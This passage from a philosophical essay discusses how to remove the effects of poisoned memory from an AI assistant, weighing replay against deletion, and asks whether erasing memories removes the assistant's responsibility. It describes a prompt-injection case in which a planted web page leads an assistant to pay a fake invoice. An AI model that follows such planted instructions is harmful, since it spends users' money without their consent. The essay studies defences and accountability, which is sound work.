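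A defender of replay can reply that the original exchange had to be removed anyway. The assistant proposed shop B because of Monday's message, so an operator who wants to remove the message's influence can't keep that proposal. Simple deletion preserves the memory only because it leaves the influence in place. The rebuilt agent also has exactly the memories of the reference agent, as the counterfactual standard requires.

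This reply answers the complaint that replay destroys true memories, since removing everything downstream of the record would destroy the same ones, but it doesn't justify the false memories that replay creates. An assistant with a gap where Tuesday's exchange used to be may ask the user which shop to use, while one with a false memory of approval may order from shop A and cite the user's consent. The tests by Yao and colleagues couldn't reveal this problem because they compared the rebuilt agent with a reference agent built from the same fixed observations, and the reference agent would have the same false memories.

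An operator could label the affected exchanges as reconstructed or remove them, but the match would then be inexact because the reference agent has no such labels or gaps. I would accept an inexact match for an assistant that will keep working for the same user.

 The user needs an assistant that is right about what they agreed to more than one that matches an agent that never existed.

### Responsibility after erasure

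Suppose a planted web page led the assistant to pay a fake invoice with the user's money. The operator then erases the page, the payment and everything derived from them from the assistant's memory. The payment still happened, but the assistant has no record of making it.

Locke called "person" a "forensic term", meaning a term for assigning actions and their merit. He held that someone is no more concerned in past actions they can't connect to their present self "than if they had never been done". On that view, the assistant is no longer responsible for the payment.

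Locke knew that courts still punish people for what they did while drunk, even if they remember nothing. He explained that a court can prove the act but can't tell whether the loss of memory is real. This explanation doesn't fit agents as well, because an auditor can inspect a memory store and confirm that the record is gone. But if lost memory were an excuse, an operator could delete the record to create one.

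Reid's view gives a better rule. Memory is only one kind of evidence about who did something, and the operator's payment log is another. The assistant made the payment whether or not it can remember making it.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, took a position between these two. He argued that a person can deserve less for what their earlier self did if their psychological connection to that self has weakened. An assistant that has lost 6% of its memories would hardly qualify for such a reduction, and it is unclear whether an AI agent can deserve anything at all.

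The user will mostly want to know who will return the money and whether it could happen again. Erasing the assistant's memory doesn't change what the operator owes, although the operator needs records outside the agent to show which agent made the payment. Whether it could happen again depends on whether the erasure meets the causal standard. If the operator removed the planted instruction and everything that came from it, there is less reason to restrict the assistant. If the operator erased only the memory of the payment, the assistant may pay the next fake invoice too, and it won't be able to tell anyone it has paid one before.
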